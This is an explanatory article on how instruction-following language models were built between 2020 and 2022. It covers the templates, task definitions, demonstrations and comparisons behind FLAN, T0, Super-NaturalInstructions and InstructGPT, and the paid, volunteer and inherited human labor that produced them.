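# The human labor and cost of instruction and demonstration datasets, 2020–2022

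## Why instruction-following models needed written examples

An instruction-following language model takes a written request, such as "summarize this email", and produces text that carries it out. Researchers built the first general-purpose models of this kind between 2020 and 2022 by further training existing language models on examples of requests with suitable answers. People had to supply those examples, which they did in three ways. Academic researchers rewrote existing datasets as instructions. Other researchers, with volunteers, wrote descriptions of whole tasks. Contractors working for OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, wrote answers and ranked model outputs.

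### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. The best-known one of the period is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on a large body of text, mostly from the internet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A person gives the model any piece of text, called a prompt, and the model extends it. OpenAI sold access through an API, a service to which other companies' software could send prompts. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) described the service as "text in, text out" and the output as an attempt to match the pattern in the prompt.

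A model can continue a pattern in text without doing what someone asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". On a web page, the prompt could be one of a list of exercises, so more exercises were a sensible prediction even though they didn't answer the request.

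It is harder to say how often this happened. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show a similar case in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When a prompt in French asked for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. They chose their prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not select among the outputs. For another of the prompts, a question about a piece of code, they report that GPT-3 answered about half the time.

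Users could also get around the problem by writing a prompt whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. Brown and colleagues usually put 10 to 100 worked examples before the real question, a method they call few-shot prompting. They describe giving only an instruction, with no examples, as the most challenging setting. Ouyang and colleagues give invented but realistic prompts for both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, its instruction-following version. A GPT-3 user who wanted a simple summary might paste a passage after "My second grader asked me what this passage means" and end with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms", leaving the model to complete the anecdote. An InstructGPT user could just write "Summarize this for a second-grade student".

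GPT-3 could do at least some of the work before anyone trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI says that the further training, which produced InstructGPT, "unlocks" existing abilities, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training and could teach little that was new. The small amount of training doesn't rule out some new learning, but few-shot prompting did close part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. OpenAI's labelers, the contractors it paid to write and judge text, preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to GPT-3's with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time.

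Some web pages, such as trivia sites, present questions with their answers. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) suspect that such pages explain much of what base models can do from an instruction alone. But next-word prediction does not itself make an answer the usual continuation of a request. Written examples supply that pattern because each one consists of a request followed by an answer.

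### One request, four kinds of data

Instruction tuning further trains a base model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it follows instructions it was not trained on. The examples can take several forms, and a single request, such as one to summarize an email, can appear in all of them.

Suppose a research dataset already holds ten thousand emails, each with a summary. A template is a reusable sentence with blanks that turns every record into an instruction and its answer: "Here is an email: {email}. What does the sender want, in one sentence?" The blank takes the email, and the stored summary serves as the answer. A program does the filling in, so one sentence of human writing yields ten thousand examples. Sanh and colleagues built the training data for their model T0 this way. One of their templates, for a dataset about logical inference, reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also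 true that {Hypothesis}?", with yes, maybe and no as the possible answers. They also let contributors turn a task around, which here would mean giving the model the summary and asking for the email. (They call their templates "prompts", which invites confusion with the text that a user types.)

A task definition describes the whole job once, for every email in the set. It might tell the reader to state in one sentence what the sender wants and by when, without copying from the email. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra et al., 2022) adds examples of correct and incorrect outputs, each with a short explanation. An incorrect summary might repeat the greeting and leave out the deadline. The dataset's definitions average 57 words, while the instructions in FLAN, a template-based dataset from Google, average 8 by the paper's count. The extra words help make the task clear to someone who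 has never seen it, but the emails and correct summaries must still come from elsewhere, often an existing dataset.

A labeler can write a demonstration for a prompt that has no stored answer. For example, someone might paste an email into a text box and type "what does she actually need from me?" The labeler reads the email, works out what the person wants, and writes the reply that a good model should give. In the simplest case, each written reply becomes one training example.

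A comparison is a person's judgment that one model output is better than another for the same prompt. Here the model writes several summaries of the email and the labeler picks the best. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine outputs at a time because one ranking produces a comparison for every pair of outputs, which gives six comparisons for four outputs and thirty-six for nine.

The demonstration in this example also differs from the template in the source of its request. "What does she actually need from me?" is a realistic prompt because it resembles what people ask when they want something from a model. A benchmark item exists to test a model, and its builders usually choose tasks that a program can grade. Either kind of prompt can receive a careful answer, so the supply of realistic prompts and the labor of answering them need to be accounted for separately.

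### How the examples change the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers, so the model learns to continue a request with an answer. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, going through the set 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations held out of training, yet people's ratings of its outputs kept improving. Training on templates or task definitions works in much the same way, except that the answers come from a dataset instead of a labeler.

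A reward model is trained on comparisons to predict which output labelers would prefer. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Training adjusts it so that, of two outputs for the same prompt, the one the labeler preferred gets the higher number. A wide gap between the numbers means a confident prediction. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues picked the preferred output about 72% of the time for labelers whose comparisons were used in training, and about 70% for other labelers. That makes them a rough substitute for a person's judgment, though labelers did not agree with one another much more often.

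In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model that has already been through SFT writes an output for a prompt, a reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody writes or ranks anything during this loop. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 customer prompts without human-written answers, so RLHF needs many prompts even where it needs no new demonstrations. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, because a model can otherwise settle on outputs that the reward model overrates. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, which limited the loss of performance on academic tests.

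### The main dates

- May and June 2020: Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of users on June 11.
- January 2021: OpenAI put the first InstructGPT model on the API. Its training used demonstrations but no comparisons.
- April 2021: Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, released Natural Instructions, a dataset of 61 tasks with written definitions.
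- September 2021: Google researchers presented FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that they had instruction-tuned on more than 60 datasets by means of templates.
- October 2021: Sanh and colleagues released T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, along with its templates.
- January and March 2022: OpenAI announced on January 27 that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues followed in March.
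- April 2022: Wang and colleagues released Super-NaturalInstructions, with 1,616 tasks.
- November 2022: OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, which it called a sibling of InstructGPT. The company used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### What would count as a limiting factor

The first InstructGPT model appeared about eight months after the GPT-3 paper, and FLAN appeared about sixteen months after it. Four factors could explain why these models didn't appear sooner: ideas, compute, the cost of data, and access to realistic prompts. A factor was limiting if having it earlier, with everything else unchanged, would have led to the models sooner.

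This test is stricter than asking what the models required, because an input can be indispensable and expensive without having set the date. If GPT-3 had arrived a year earlier and then sat unused until somebody thought of instruction tuning, the base model would not have been the limit. If two inputs were both missing until the same month, having only one of them earlier would have changed nothing, so the test would wrongly rule out both unless they were considered together. The inputs also depend on each other, since OpenAI could collect customers' prompts only because it had a model that customers wanted to use. All four inputs may have been available early, in which case the date depended on what researchers chose to work on. The answer may also differ between OpenAI, which had GPT-3 and paying users, and a university group with neither.

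The first possible limit is ideas, meaning that some group had a capable base model, a budget and suitable prompts, and lacked only the method. An early attempt that failed until somebody published a new technique would be good evidence of that, while a workable proposal that lay unused for years would be evidence against it. The date that matters is that of the idea of training a model on whatever people ask, which is broader than training it to summarize. The age of the components therefore settles less than one might expect. Researchers had developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games by 2017 and had since applied it to summaries, and OpenAI called it "an existing technique".

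Building an instruction-following model takes compute at two stages, first to train the base model and then to train it on instructions. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second sustained for one day. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3's original training, 4.9 for SFT of the same model and 60 for RLHF. The last two figures cover only the instruction training, for an organization that already had GPT-3, and don't show whether the base model had to be so large. A lack of compute would explain why instruction-following models did not appear earlier if the examples help only models larger than any trained before 2020, but not if smaller models from that time gain as much from them.

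The cost of data covers both hours of work and money. Projects that shrank or stopped for lack of funds, or new models that followed quickly once examples became cheaper to produce, would be better evidence that cost delayed instruction-following models than a high total would be. The organization that paid a high total might have been able to pay the same sum a year earlier. The case would weaken if the total was small compared with what the same groups already spent on other datasets and computation, or if a cheaper way to write equally good examples had been available all along and nobody had used it.

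Comparing two models would test whether access to realistic prompts was the limiting factor. Both would start from the same base model, with one trained on academic tasks and the other on users' requests, and both would be tested on new requests from users. If the model trained on users' requests did clearly better, that would support this explanation, provided that groups without customers had no good way to imitate such requests. If prompts made up by researchers or labelers work about as well, access was not the limit. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI had labelers write prompts for the first InstructGPT model, then collected customers' prompts through that model. A shortage of realistic prompts could therefore have held back the models of 2022 without delaying the one of January 2021.

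## Turning existing academic datasets into instructions

By 2021, language-processing researchers had built well over a hundred labeled datasets, mostly to train and test single-task models. A labeled dataset holds many records of one kind, such as movie reviews, each with a correct answer, such as "positive". The template route reuses these datasets to train one model on many tasks. A team chooses datasets, writes templates, fills them from the records, limits how much each dataset contributes, and fine-tunes a base model on the mixture. Only the templates require new writing. The two best-known projects, Google's FLAN and the volunteer-built T0, needed between a few hundred and about two thousand templates.

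### One record, two templates

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Each record contains both texts and a label giving the answer. FLAN's training data included the Adversarial NLI dataset. In one of its records, the premise is a paragraph about a botanical garden in Bogotá, Colombia, and the hypothesis is that the garden is in South America. This record appears in *FLAN 500*, a sample of filled-in FLAN templates from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, but only in the reversed form, which leaves out the label. The left column below shows the record in an ordinary template for that dataset, with the answer the text supports.

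| | Ordinary template | Reversed template |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The paragraph, then "Can we draw the following conclusion?", the hypothesis, and the options "Yes", "It's impossible to say" and "No" | "Generate a context and a hypothesis." |
| What the model learns to write | "Yes" | The paragraph, followed by the hypothesis |

Reversing the task gives the model practice in writing, not just in choosing an answer as the ordinary template does. But the stored text was not written to answer the new instruction, so a fluent instruction can have an answer that would be of little use to a person who typed it. In the same sample, "Generate a short movie review that has positive sentiment" has the one-word answer "exciting". Another template tells the model that the speaker took a test at school and wants to know what the question was. The correct answer is a question about tools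 for collecting weather information, which nobody could have guessed from the instruction.

### FLAN's 620 templates

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) reused existing datasets to build FLAN because creating many tasks from scratch "would be resource-intensive", as they explain in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 datasets from a public library, TensorFlow Datasets, and sorted them into twelve clusters by task, such as translation, summarization, and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, 620 in all, and up to three of each ten reversed the task. The paper credits four of its nine authors with implementing the tasks, so a handful of people probably wrote all the templates.

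During training, a program picked one of the ten templates at random for each record. If a question had a fixed set of answers, the researchers listed them after the question, as in the table above. Without the list, a model might spread its probability across many ways of saying yes, which would make a comparison of "yes" with "no" misleading.

The datasets also needed balancing. One NLI dataset in the mixture had 250 training records, while another had more than half a million pairs in total. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, so the whole mixture could not exceed 1.86 million. They also limited how often the larger datasets came up. If dataset *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* examples, the chance of drawing the next example from it is

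min(*n<sub>i</sub>*, 3,000) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> min(*n<sub>j</sub>*, 3,000).

Under this rule a dataset with 30,000 examples comes up fifteen times as often as one with 200, instead of 150 times as often.

To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers evaluated it on kinds of tasks it had not trained on, using a separately trained model for each test. The model tested on NLI had trained on no NLI or paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks overlap. Given only an instruction, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count somewhat favors FLAN because it uses whichever template did best on a small development set, but the gains over FLAN's base model were large on most tasks.

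### T0's volunteers

T0 came out of BigScience, a year-long open research project that Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face started. Its organizers put out an open call for templates. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that 36 people at 24 institutions in 8 countries responded. Their templates make up the Public Pool of Prompts (P3). Most of the contributors were machine learning researchers or engineers, according to BigScience's *Dataset Card for P3*. They worked in PromptSource, a browser tool that shows a template filled in with a real record each time its writer saves it.

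The main rule was that a template had to be grammatical and make sense to a native English speaker who had never seen the task. The organizers rejected templates that required counting or numbering, so a model that had to find an answer in a passage copied out the words instead of giving their position. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes further rules that banned code and required the answer to appear without a lead-in such as "The answer is". Another contributor reviewed each template before it joined the pool.

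Besides setting these rules, the organizers encouraged contributors to write five to ten or more varied templates for each dataset, because a base model's performance can depend heavily on wording. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 an NLI dataset in ten wordings, it got 58.8% right with one and did little better than chance with the other nine. Some of the volunteers' templates are inventive. In one, for a dataset of question pairs, the speaker is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

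Anyone with accepted templates for at least three datasets received co-authorship of the T0 paper, which lists about forty people. At the pool's average of eleven or twelve templates per dataset, three datasets would mean roughly 35 templates. A template averages about 14 words or word pieces, not counting the blanks, so the writing would fit on a page or two, though reading the datasets and checking the output would add to the work.

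Published totals for P3 differ slightly. One version of the T0 paper counts 1,939 templates for 171 datasets and another counts 2,073 for 177. The number of contributors differs more. In the PromptSource paper, Bach and colleagues count almost 50 people from more than 25 institutions in 10 countries, and BigScience's page about the tool also gives 50. Neither source explains the increase from 36, but 50 is probably a later count, because volunteers kept adding templates after T0 came out and the PromptSource paper describes the pool as of January 2022. The pool had grown only slightly by then, from about 2,000 templates in mid-October to 2,052.

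T0 used only a small part of this collection. Its training mixture had 39 datasets and about 310 templates, an average of eight per dataset. Sanh and colleagues held out four kinds of task for testing and, to keep the comparison fair, left out every dataset on which OpenAI had evaluated GPT-3. They sampled datasets in proportion to size, but counted any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

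### Who wrote the answers

A count of the people behind FLAN or T0 can easily miss those who produced the answers years earlier. For example, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, were hired to write sentences for the Adversarial NLI dataset that a model would misjudge. One of them wrote the hypothesis that the botanical garden was in South America. Google's researchers later turned it into an instruction for FLAN by adding "Can we draw the following conclusion?" and a list of options.

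FLAN also used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bach and colleagues describe as 570,000 sentence pairs written and labeled by hand. In 2015, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Stanford showed photo captions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such tasks. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A year later, another Stanford group built SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset that is also in FLAN's mixture. Crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote more than 100,000 questions about them and marked the answers. T0's mixture includes SciQ, a dataset of science questions that crowdworkers helped write.

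Instruction datasets built from academic datasets reuse annotation that people did, usually for pay, for an earlier project. This inherited labor is much greater than the new work of writing templates. FLAN's researchers wrote ten templates for SNLI and could apply them to 30,000 existing answers, about one in nineteen of the pairs available. Producing those answers had cost money, but the team training the model did not have to pay for it.

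Some of the work that went into the existing datasets was not done by paid annotators. The RACE dataset takes its questions from school examinations, and the news summarization datasets use text that journalists wrote for their readers. For movie, restaurant and product reviews, the labels came from the reviewers' own star ratings. Such labels can be wrong when they are reused for a new purpose. In the FLAN sample that Hugging Face hosts, one reviewer calls an action film a "terrific movie" and recommends watching it with friends for the laughs, but the stored sentiment answer is "negative". A model trained on this example is given the wrong answer.

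Judging by the papers that Wei and colleagues cite, only seven of FLAN's 62 datasets date from 2020 or later. A team building something like FLAN at the end of 2019 could therefore have used at least 55 of them.

### Datasets mattered more than extra wordings

Both teams ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. These help separate the value of the old datasets from the value of the new sentences.

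Wei and colleagues held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and questions that the model must answer from memory, then trained on up to seven other clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose as they added clusters and had not leveled off at seven, though sentiment analysis added almost nothing. They added the clusters in order from most tasks to fewest, so the experiment can't show which cluster helped most. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one also raised performance, by almost 10% on average.

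Additional templates helped much less. The researchers trained with one, four and ten templates per dataset, and the number made very little difference when each cluster had one dataset and none when each had four. This surprised them because they had written ten templates to keep the model from depending on any particular wording.

Training with instructions still improved results. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on bare inputs and outputs, with no template. It averaged 37.3 on four kinds of unseen task, against 55.2 for the model trained with instructions. Part of that gap could come from a mismatch, because the model trained without instructions was given them only during testing. So they trained another model with the task and dataset names in front of each input, much as earlier multi-task models had used a short tag, and tested it with names as well. It scored 47.0, about eight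 points below the model trained with instructions, even though its test inputs resembled its training inputs.

Instructions can also hurt performance on tests that consist of finishing a sentence or a story, which a base model does anyway. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. On one of them, HellaSwag, T0 scored 34% with instructions and 58% after Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the test.

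For T0, extra wordings mattered more. Sanh and colleagues found that training with one template per dataset raised the median score on one NLI dataset from 52% to 79%. Increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 improved the median on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between different wordings of the test on 7. Adding templates that changed the original task, including reversed ones, improved the median on 9 of the 11. Templates that asked for a question to fit an answer therefore seem to have been useful, even though no one would type such a request. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, and then to 55, raised the median each time on all five datasets that could be compared, but did not reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

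Sanh and colleagues suggest that extra templates helped T0 but not FLAN because T0's templates varied more in length and style. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two models differ in other ways. FLAN has about twelve times as many parameters as T0, and Wei and colleagues suspect that models of that size don't easily overfit to one task. Size clearly affected some of these results, since Google's smaller models got worse on unseen tasks after the same training.

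Even in T0's results, the first template for a dataset brought most of the benefit and later ones added less. Judging by FLAN's results, one template for each of the 62 datasets might have worked nearly as well as ten. That could have cut the new writing to a tenth, but the model would still have needed all the answers already in the datasets.

### Tasks that nobody had made into a dataset

A team can write templates only for tasks that someone has already turned into a dataset. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN failed at some very simple requests, such as returning the second word of a sentence. When they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish. No cluster in its training data covered picking out a word by position. The data included eight translation datasets, which may have taught the model to treat the name of a language as a request to translate.

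BigScience's choices narrowed the range further. Sanh and colleagues left out datasets that were not in English, contained programming code, or required specialist knowledge of subjects such as biomedicine. They also avoided datasets built from forums and social media, because these might contain harmful text. That was a reasonable precaution, but it excluded some sources of informal writing. The rule against counting and numbering excluded requests such as "give me the third item on this list".

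FLAN could process at most 1,024 words or word pieces at a time, and the average input in most summarization datasets is longer. For that reason, the researchers did not test FLAN on summarization, though they did train it on the task.

FLAN's mixture includes a dataset of emails with subject lines as the answers, which is close to what a request to summarize an email needs but not enough. Ten templates can provide ten ways to ask for a subject line, but they can't cover "what does she actually need from me?" because no record contains the answer. Templates only change how a person asks for an existing answer, so someone has to write any new kind of answer. This gap counted against both datasets when OpenAI later tested them on its customers' prompts.

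## Task definitions written by researchers and volunteers

A template is usually too short to explain an unfamiliar task. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and at Arizona State University collected full task descriptions instead. For the 61 tasks in Natural Instructions (2021), four authors reused instructions that other researchers had written for paid crowdworkers. Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) has 1,616 tasks, with instructions written or adapted by 88 unpaid students and researchers.

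### Instructions first written for crowdworkers

Researchers who hire crowdworkers to write a dataset's questions and answers give them instructions on what to write, what to avoid and what a good answer looks like. A model needs much of the same information. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* describes how Mishra and colleagues requested these instructions, along with the workers' raw output, from the creators of nine datasets, mostly for question answering. Daniel Khashabi, one of the paper's four authors, had co-written three of the nine datasets, which supplied 32 of the 61 tasks.

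Crowdworkers usually go through several steps to produce one record. For QASC, a dataset of science questions that each depend on two facts, they picked a topic word, found a related fact, combined the two facts, and wrote a question, its answer and some wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues turned each step into a separate task, which produced seven tasks from QASC and nineteen from MC-TACO, a dataset about when events happen and how long they last. Some of these steps, such as deciding whether a passage is offensive, had no counterpart in the template collection behind T0.

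The original instructions varied widely. Some explained the job mostly through examples, while QASC's had no examples of bad answers. The researchers therefore sorted the content into one set of fields, or schema. One author filled in the fields and another checked them. They also fixed mistakes, cut repetition, and wrote any missing negative examples and explanations. An annotator then revised each task with the dataset's authors, about three times on average. The process took 6 to 34 hours per task, depending largely on how hard it was to extract the workers' answers from the raw files.

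The table shows one complete task, from MC-TACO, with some fields shortened.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Writing questions that take common sense about how long events last |
| Definition | Write a question about "event duration", based on a given sentence. Event duration means how long something typically takes. Brushing teeth, for example, takes a few minutes. |
| Emphasis and caution | The question may have more than one correct answer. |
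| Things to avoid | Questions whose answer appears in the sentence. The answer has to come from "instinct" or "common sense". |
| Positive example | For "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired", a good question is "How long did Jack play basketball?", because it asks about the duration of an event. |
| Negative example | For "He spent two hours on his homework", a bad question is "How long did he do his homework?", because the sentence gives the answer. |
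| One-line command | Ask a question about event duration based on the sentence. |
| Instance | For "During breakfast one morning, he seemed lost in thought and ignored his food", the stored output is "How long was he lost in thoughts?" |

The 61 tasks have 193,000 instances, each made up of one input and its correct output. To check whether the instructions were clear enough for a person, the researchers gave 240 instances to people who had not worked on the dataset. These people got more than 96% right.

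### What the instructions were worth to a small model

Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the words and their order match a stored answer. BART averaged 13 without instructions and 32 with them. This is a gain of 19 points, which the paper incorrectly reports as 19%.

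Without instructions, the model saw only an input and had to guess the task, which was almost impossible. The one-line command, which is about as informative as a short template, is a better baseline for measuring what a long description adds. BART scored 20 with the command alone and 30 with the definition added. Most of the improvement came from classification tasks, where a model can hardly choose the right label without being told the options. The score on those tasks rose from 7 to 50.

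BART also beat a version of GPT-3 more than a thousand times its size, by 32 to 24, but only when the instructions included negative examples, which show what not to do. Without them, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35, so the negative examples had mostly hurt the larger model's performance.

To estimate the best score BART could reach, the researchers trained a separate copy on each task's own labeled data. These copies averaged 66, so instructions had closed a little over a third of the gap between BART's score without instructions and the copies' average. Adding training tasks raised BART's score on unseen tasks only when the added tasks had instructions, which gave the researchers a good reason to collect more tasks.

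### An open call on GitHub

In June 2021 the group put its 61 tasks in a public GitHub repository. AI2 (2021) asked for help in its September newsletter, telling readers they might "even be a co-author on the resulting publication". The deadline was September 15, according to the repository's front page, *A Repository of Community-Driven Natural Instructions*. By mid-October, contributors had submitted over 1,500 tasks, according to a later copy of the page in Ecosyste.ms' *Expanding natural instructions*. Collecting the tasks took about four months, and cleaning them up and writing the paper took about six more. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) first presented the dataset in April 2022 as *Benchmarking Generalization via In-Context Instructions on 1,600+ Language Tasks*.

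Contributors submitted one file per task, containing a definition, positive and negative examples, and between about 100 and 6,500 instances. They could invent a task, but most started from an existing dataset, and the organizers encouraged them to use its original crowdworker instructions if they could get them. The schema was simpler than the earlier one, with a single definition replacing the separate fields for things to avoid and points to emphasize. AI2 explains on the project's website that it gave up detail in the schema for scale.

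Task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions average 57 words, down from 134 in Natural Instructions. The 1,616 definitions total about 91,000 words. Tasks have 3,106 instances on average, or about five million in total, so the dataset again relies heavily on the work of people who built earlier datasets.

Each submission went through up to three checks:

- A program tested the file for missing fields, duplicate instances and badly unbalanced labels.
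- One or two other contributors judged whether a person could do the task from the instructions alone. This usually took four to six rounds over several days.
- Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each English task and pointed out typos and unclear wording, which the organizers used to improve the text.

In the last check, crowdworkers commented on the instructions. The 576 non-English tasks did not get this check because good crowdworkers were hard to find in other languages. For Natural Instructions, crowdworkers had instead produced data by following instructions that researchers wrote.

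### Authorship instead of pay

On the front page, the organizers promised co-authorship for a "meaningful contribution", which they tentatively defined as ranking among the top 25 contributors or adding at least ten tasks. They planned to adjust these numbers to keep the list to about 35 authors. The paper has 40, including the senior researchers. At least 48 of the 88 contributors therefore did not become authors, and the acknowledgments thank them only as a group.

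"Volunteer" is also a loose description of some contributors. Wang and colleagues report that contributors either answered the public call or were students encouraged to take part for a class project in a language processing course at Arizona State. At least 17 of the 40 authors were at that university. The others included people at universities in Iran, India, Singapore and the Netherlands, and a few at companies. For a student, authorship of a paper from AI2 could be worth more than a few hundred dollars. The organizers paid no wages, but they spent time on reviews and could offer only so many places before authorship lost its value.

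Giving authorship credit by the task also affects what people submit. The rules asked contributors to make all possible tasks from a dataset before submitting them, and ten tasks from one dataset counted as much toward authorship as ten from ten different datasets. Of the 37 cause-and-effect tasks that Wang and colleagues set aside for testing, 20 come from XCOPA, which has the same questions in many languages. The count of 1,616 task files therefore overstates the number of distinct tasks.

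T0's organizers had made a similar offer of authorship a few months earlier. *NL-Augmenter*, a 2021 call of the same kind from the Association for Computational Linguistics, asked for ways to alter text datasets, also through GitHub and with a deadline in the same month. The terms for authorship have since become more formal. *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, gave contributors two points for a review and four for each new language in a task, and invited anyone with ten points to be a co-author. A similar call for *SkillsBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, drew 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors, who had to write the task instructions without using a language model.

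### Tk-Instruct against InstructGPT

Wang and colleagues used the dataset to train Tk-Instruct, starting from Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model. They trained it on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others, from twelve task types kept out of training. They also removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. For each test item, the model received the task definition, two worked examples and the new input.

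| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an example's answer | none | 28.5 |
| T5 before instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks' own data | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct scored about ten points higher than InstructGPT with a sixteenth of the parameters. Crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's output at least as good as the stored answer 77% of the time, compared with 65% for InstructGPT.

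The benchmark favored Tk-Instruct, however, because it had been trained on hundreds of tasks with the same layout and the same terse style of answer, while OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on customers' requests. A model that writes "Yes, the first sentence implies the second" loses points if the stored answer is "1". Kung and Peng (2023) measured this effect for T0 in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* T0 gave a permitted label on only 65% of classification items. When they forced it to choose among the permitted labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, higher than the 47% that a small version of Tk-Instruct scored under the same rule. T0 still did much worse on tasks that required writing.

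Kung and Peng did not run this test on InstructGPT, so nobody knows how much of its ten-point deficit came from format. The crowdworkers' ratings don't help, because they too compared each output with a stored answer in the benchmark's own style. InstructGPT may also have had an advantage, since its training data is private and could have included some of the test tasks. The experiment does show that unpaid contributors and a mid-sized public model were enough to beat OpenAI's model at standard language-processing tasks, but not whether the same holds for what customers ask.

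### More tasks or more answers

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct on different numbers of tasks and, separately, different numbers of instances per task. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled, from 48.4 with 128 tasks to 54.3 with all 757. Adding instances beyond 64 per task did not help. A model a quarter of the size performed about as well with 757 tasks as the larger one with 128, so collecting more tasks could partly make up for a lack of compute.

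Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Only-IF* (2024) describes controlled tests in which each model trained on a million examples. Models trained on fewer than 300 different instructions failed on new ones, however many examples they had of each, while those trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. The thresholds probably depend on the setup. In *ADAPT* (2025), Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh trained three small models on the twenty largest task types in Super-NaturalInstructions. Most of the improvement on outside benchmarks came from the first 5% of the training text, though the total was only about half a point to two points.

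With 64 instances for each of 757 tasks, about 48,000 examples would have been enough, around 1% of the five million in the dataset. One contributor could write 64 short answers by hand, so a new task did not need to come with a large existing dataset. Tasks that differed from those already in the collection were scarce, so contributors' time was better spent devising them.

Contributors also had to write negative examples and explanations, but these did not improve the model's score. Wang and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 with definitions alone, 49.3 with two positive examples alone, and 54.3 with both. Adding negative examples made no difference, and adding explanations lowered the score to 52.6.

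In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) found that they could delete about 60% of the text in task definitions without hurting performance. They also replaced each definition with a short form listing the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and possible labels. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 53.2 with the short form, 53.6 with the full definition and 44.3 with no definition. For training models of this size, filling in the form would have been nearly as good as writing a full definition.

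That finding may not hold for stronger models. In the same experiments, extra detail made no difference to the two smaller models but raised the largest model's score by about two points. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on varied AI-written requests. When they removed the definitions from tasks that required writing, its score fell from 44 to 35. A model that has learned to rely on instructions needs good ones when people use it, even if cruder ones would be enough for training.

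### Language researchers' idea of a task

If new kinds of task matter most, it also matters who thinks of them. Later in 2022, the Self-Instruct project, which had the same lead author, raised the objection that language-processing researchers, when asked for tasks, mostly supply tasks from their own field.

Of the dataset's 1,616 tasks, 394 are translation and about 200 are question answering. These two types, together with program execution (applying a stated rule to an input such as a list), question generation and sentiment analysis, make up just over half the dataset, which has 76 types in all. Twelve types have a single task each, including poem generation. There are 40 tasks for detecting toxic language and only 16 for summarization. The names of many types, such as textual entailment and coreference resolution, would mean nothing to most people who use a language model.

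Still, the contributors covered a much wider range of task types than the template projects did, which is an advantage even if a few types dominate. The rules did not require an existing dataset, so people could invent the program execution tasks, which include simple operations of the sort that FLAN had failed at.

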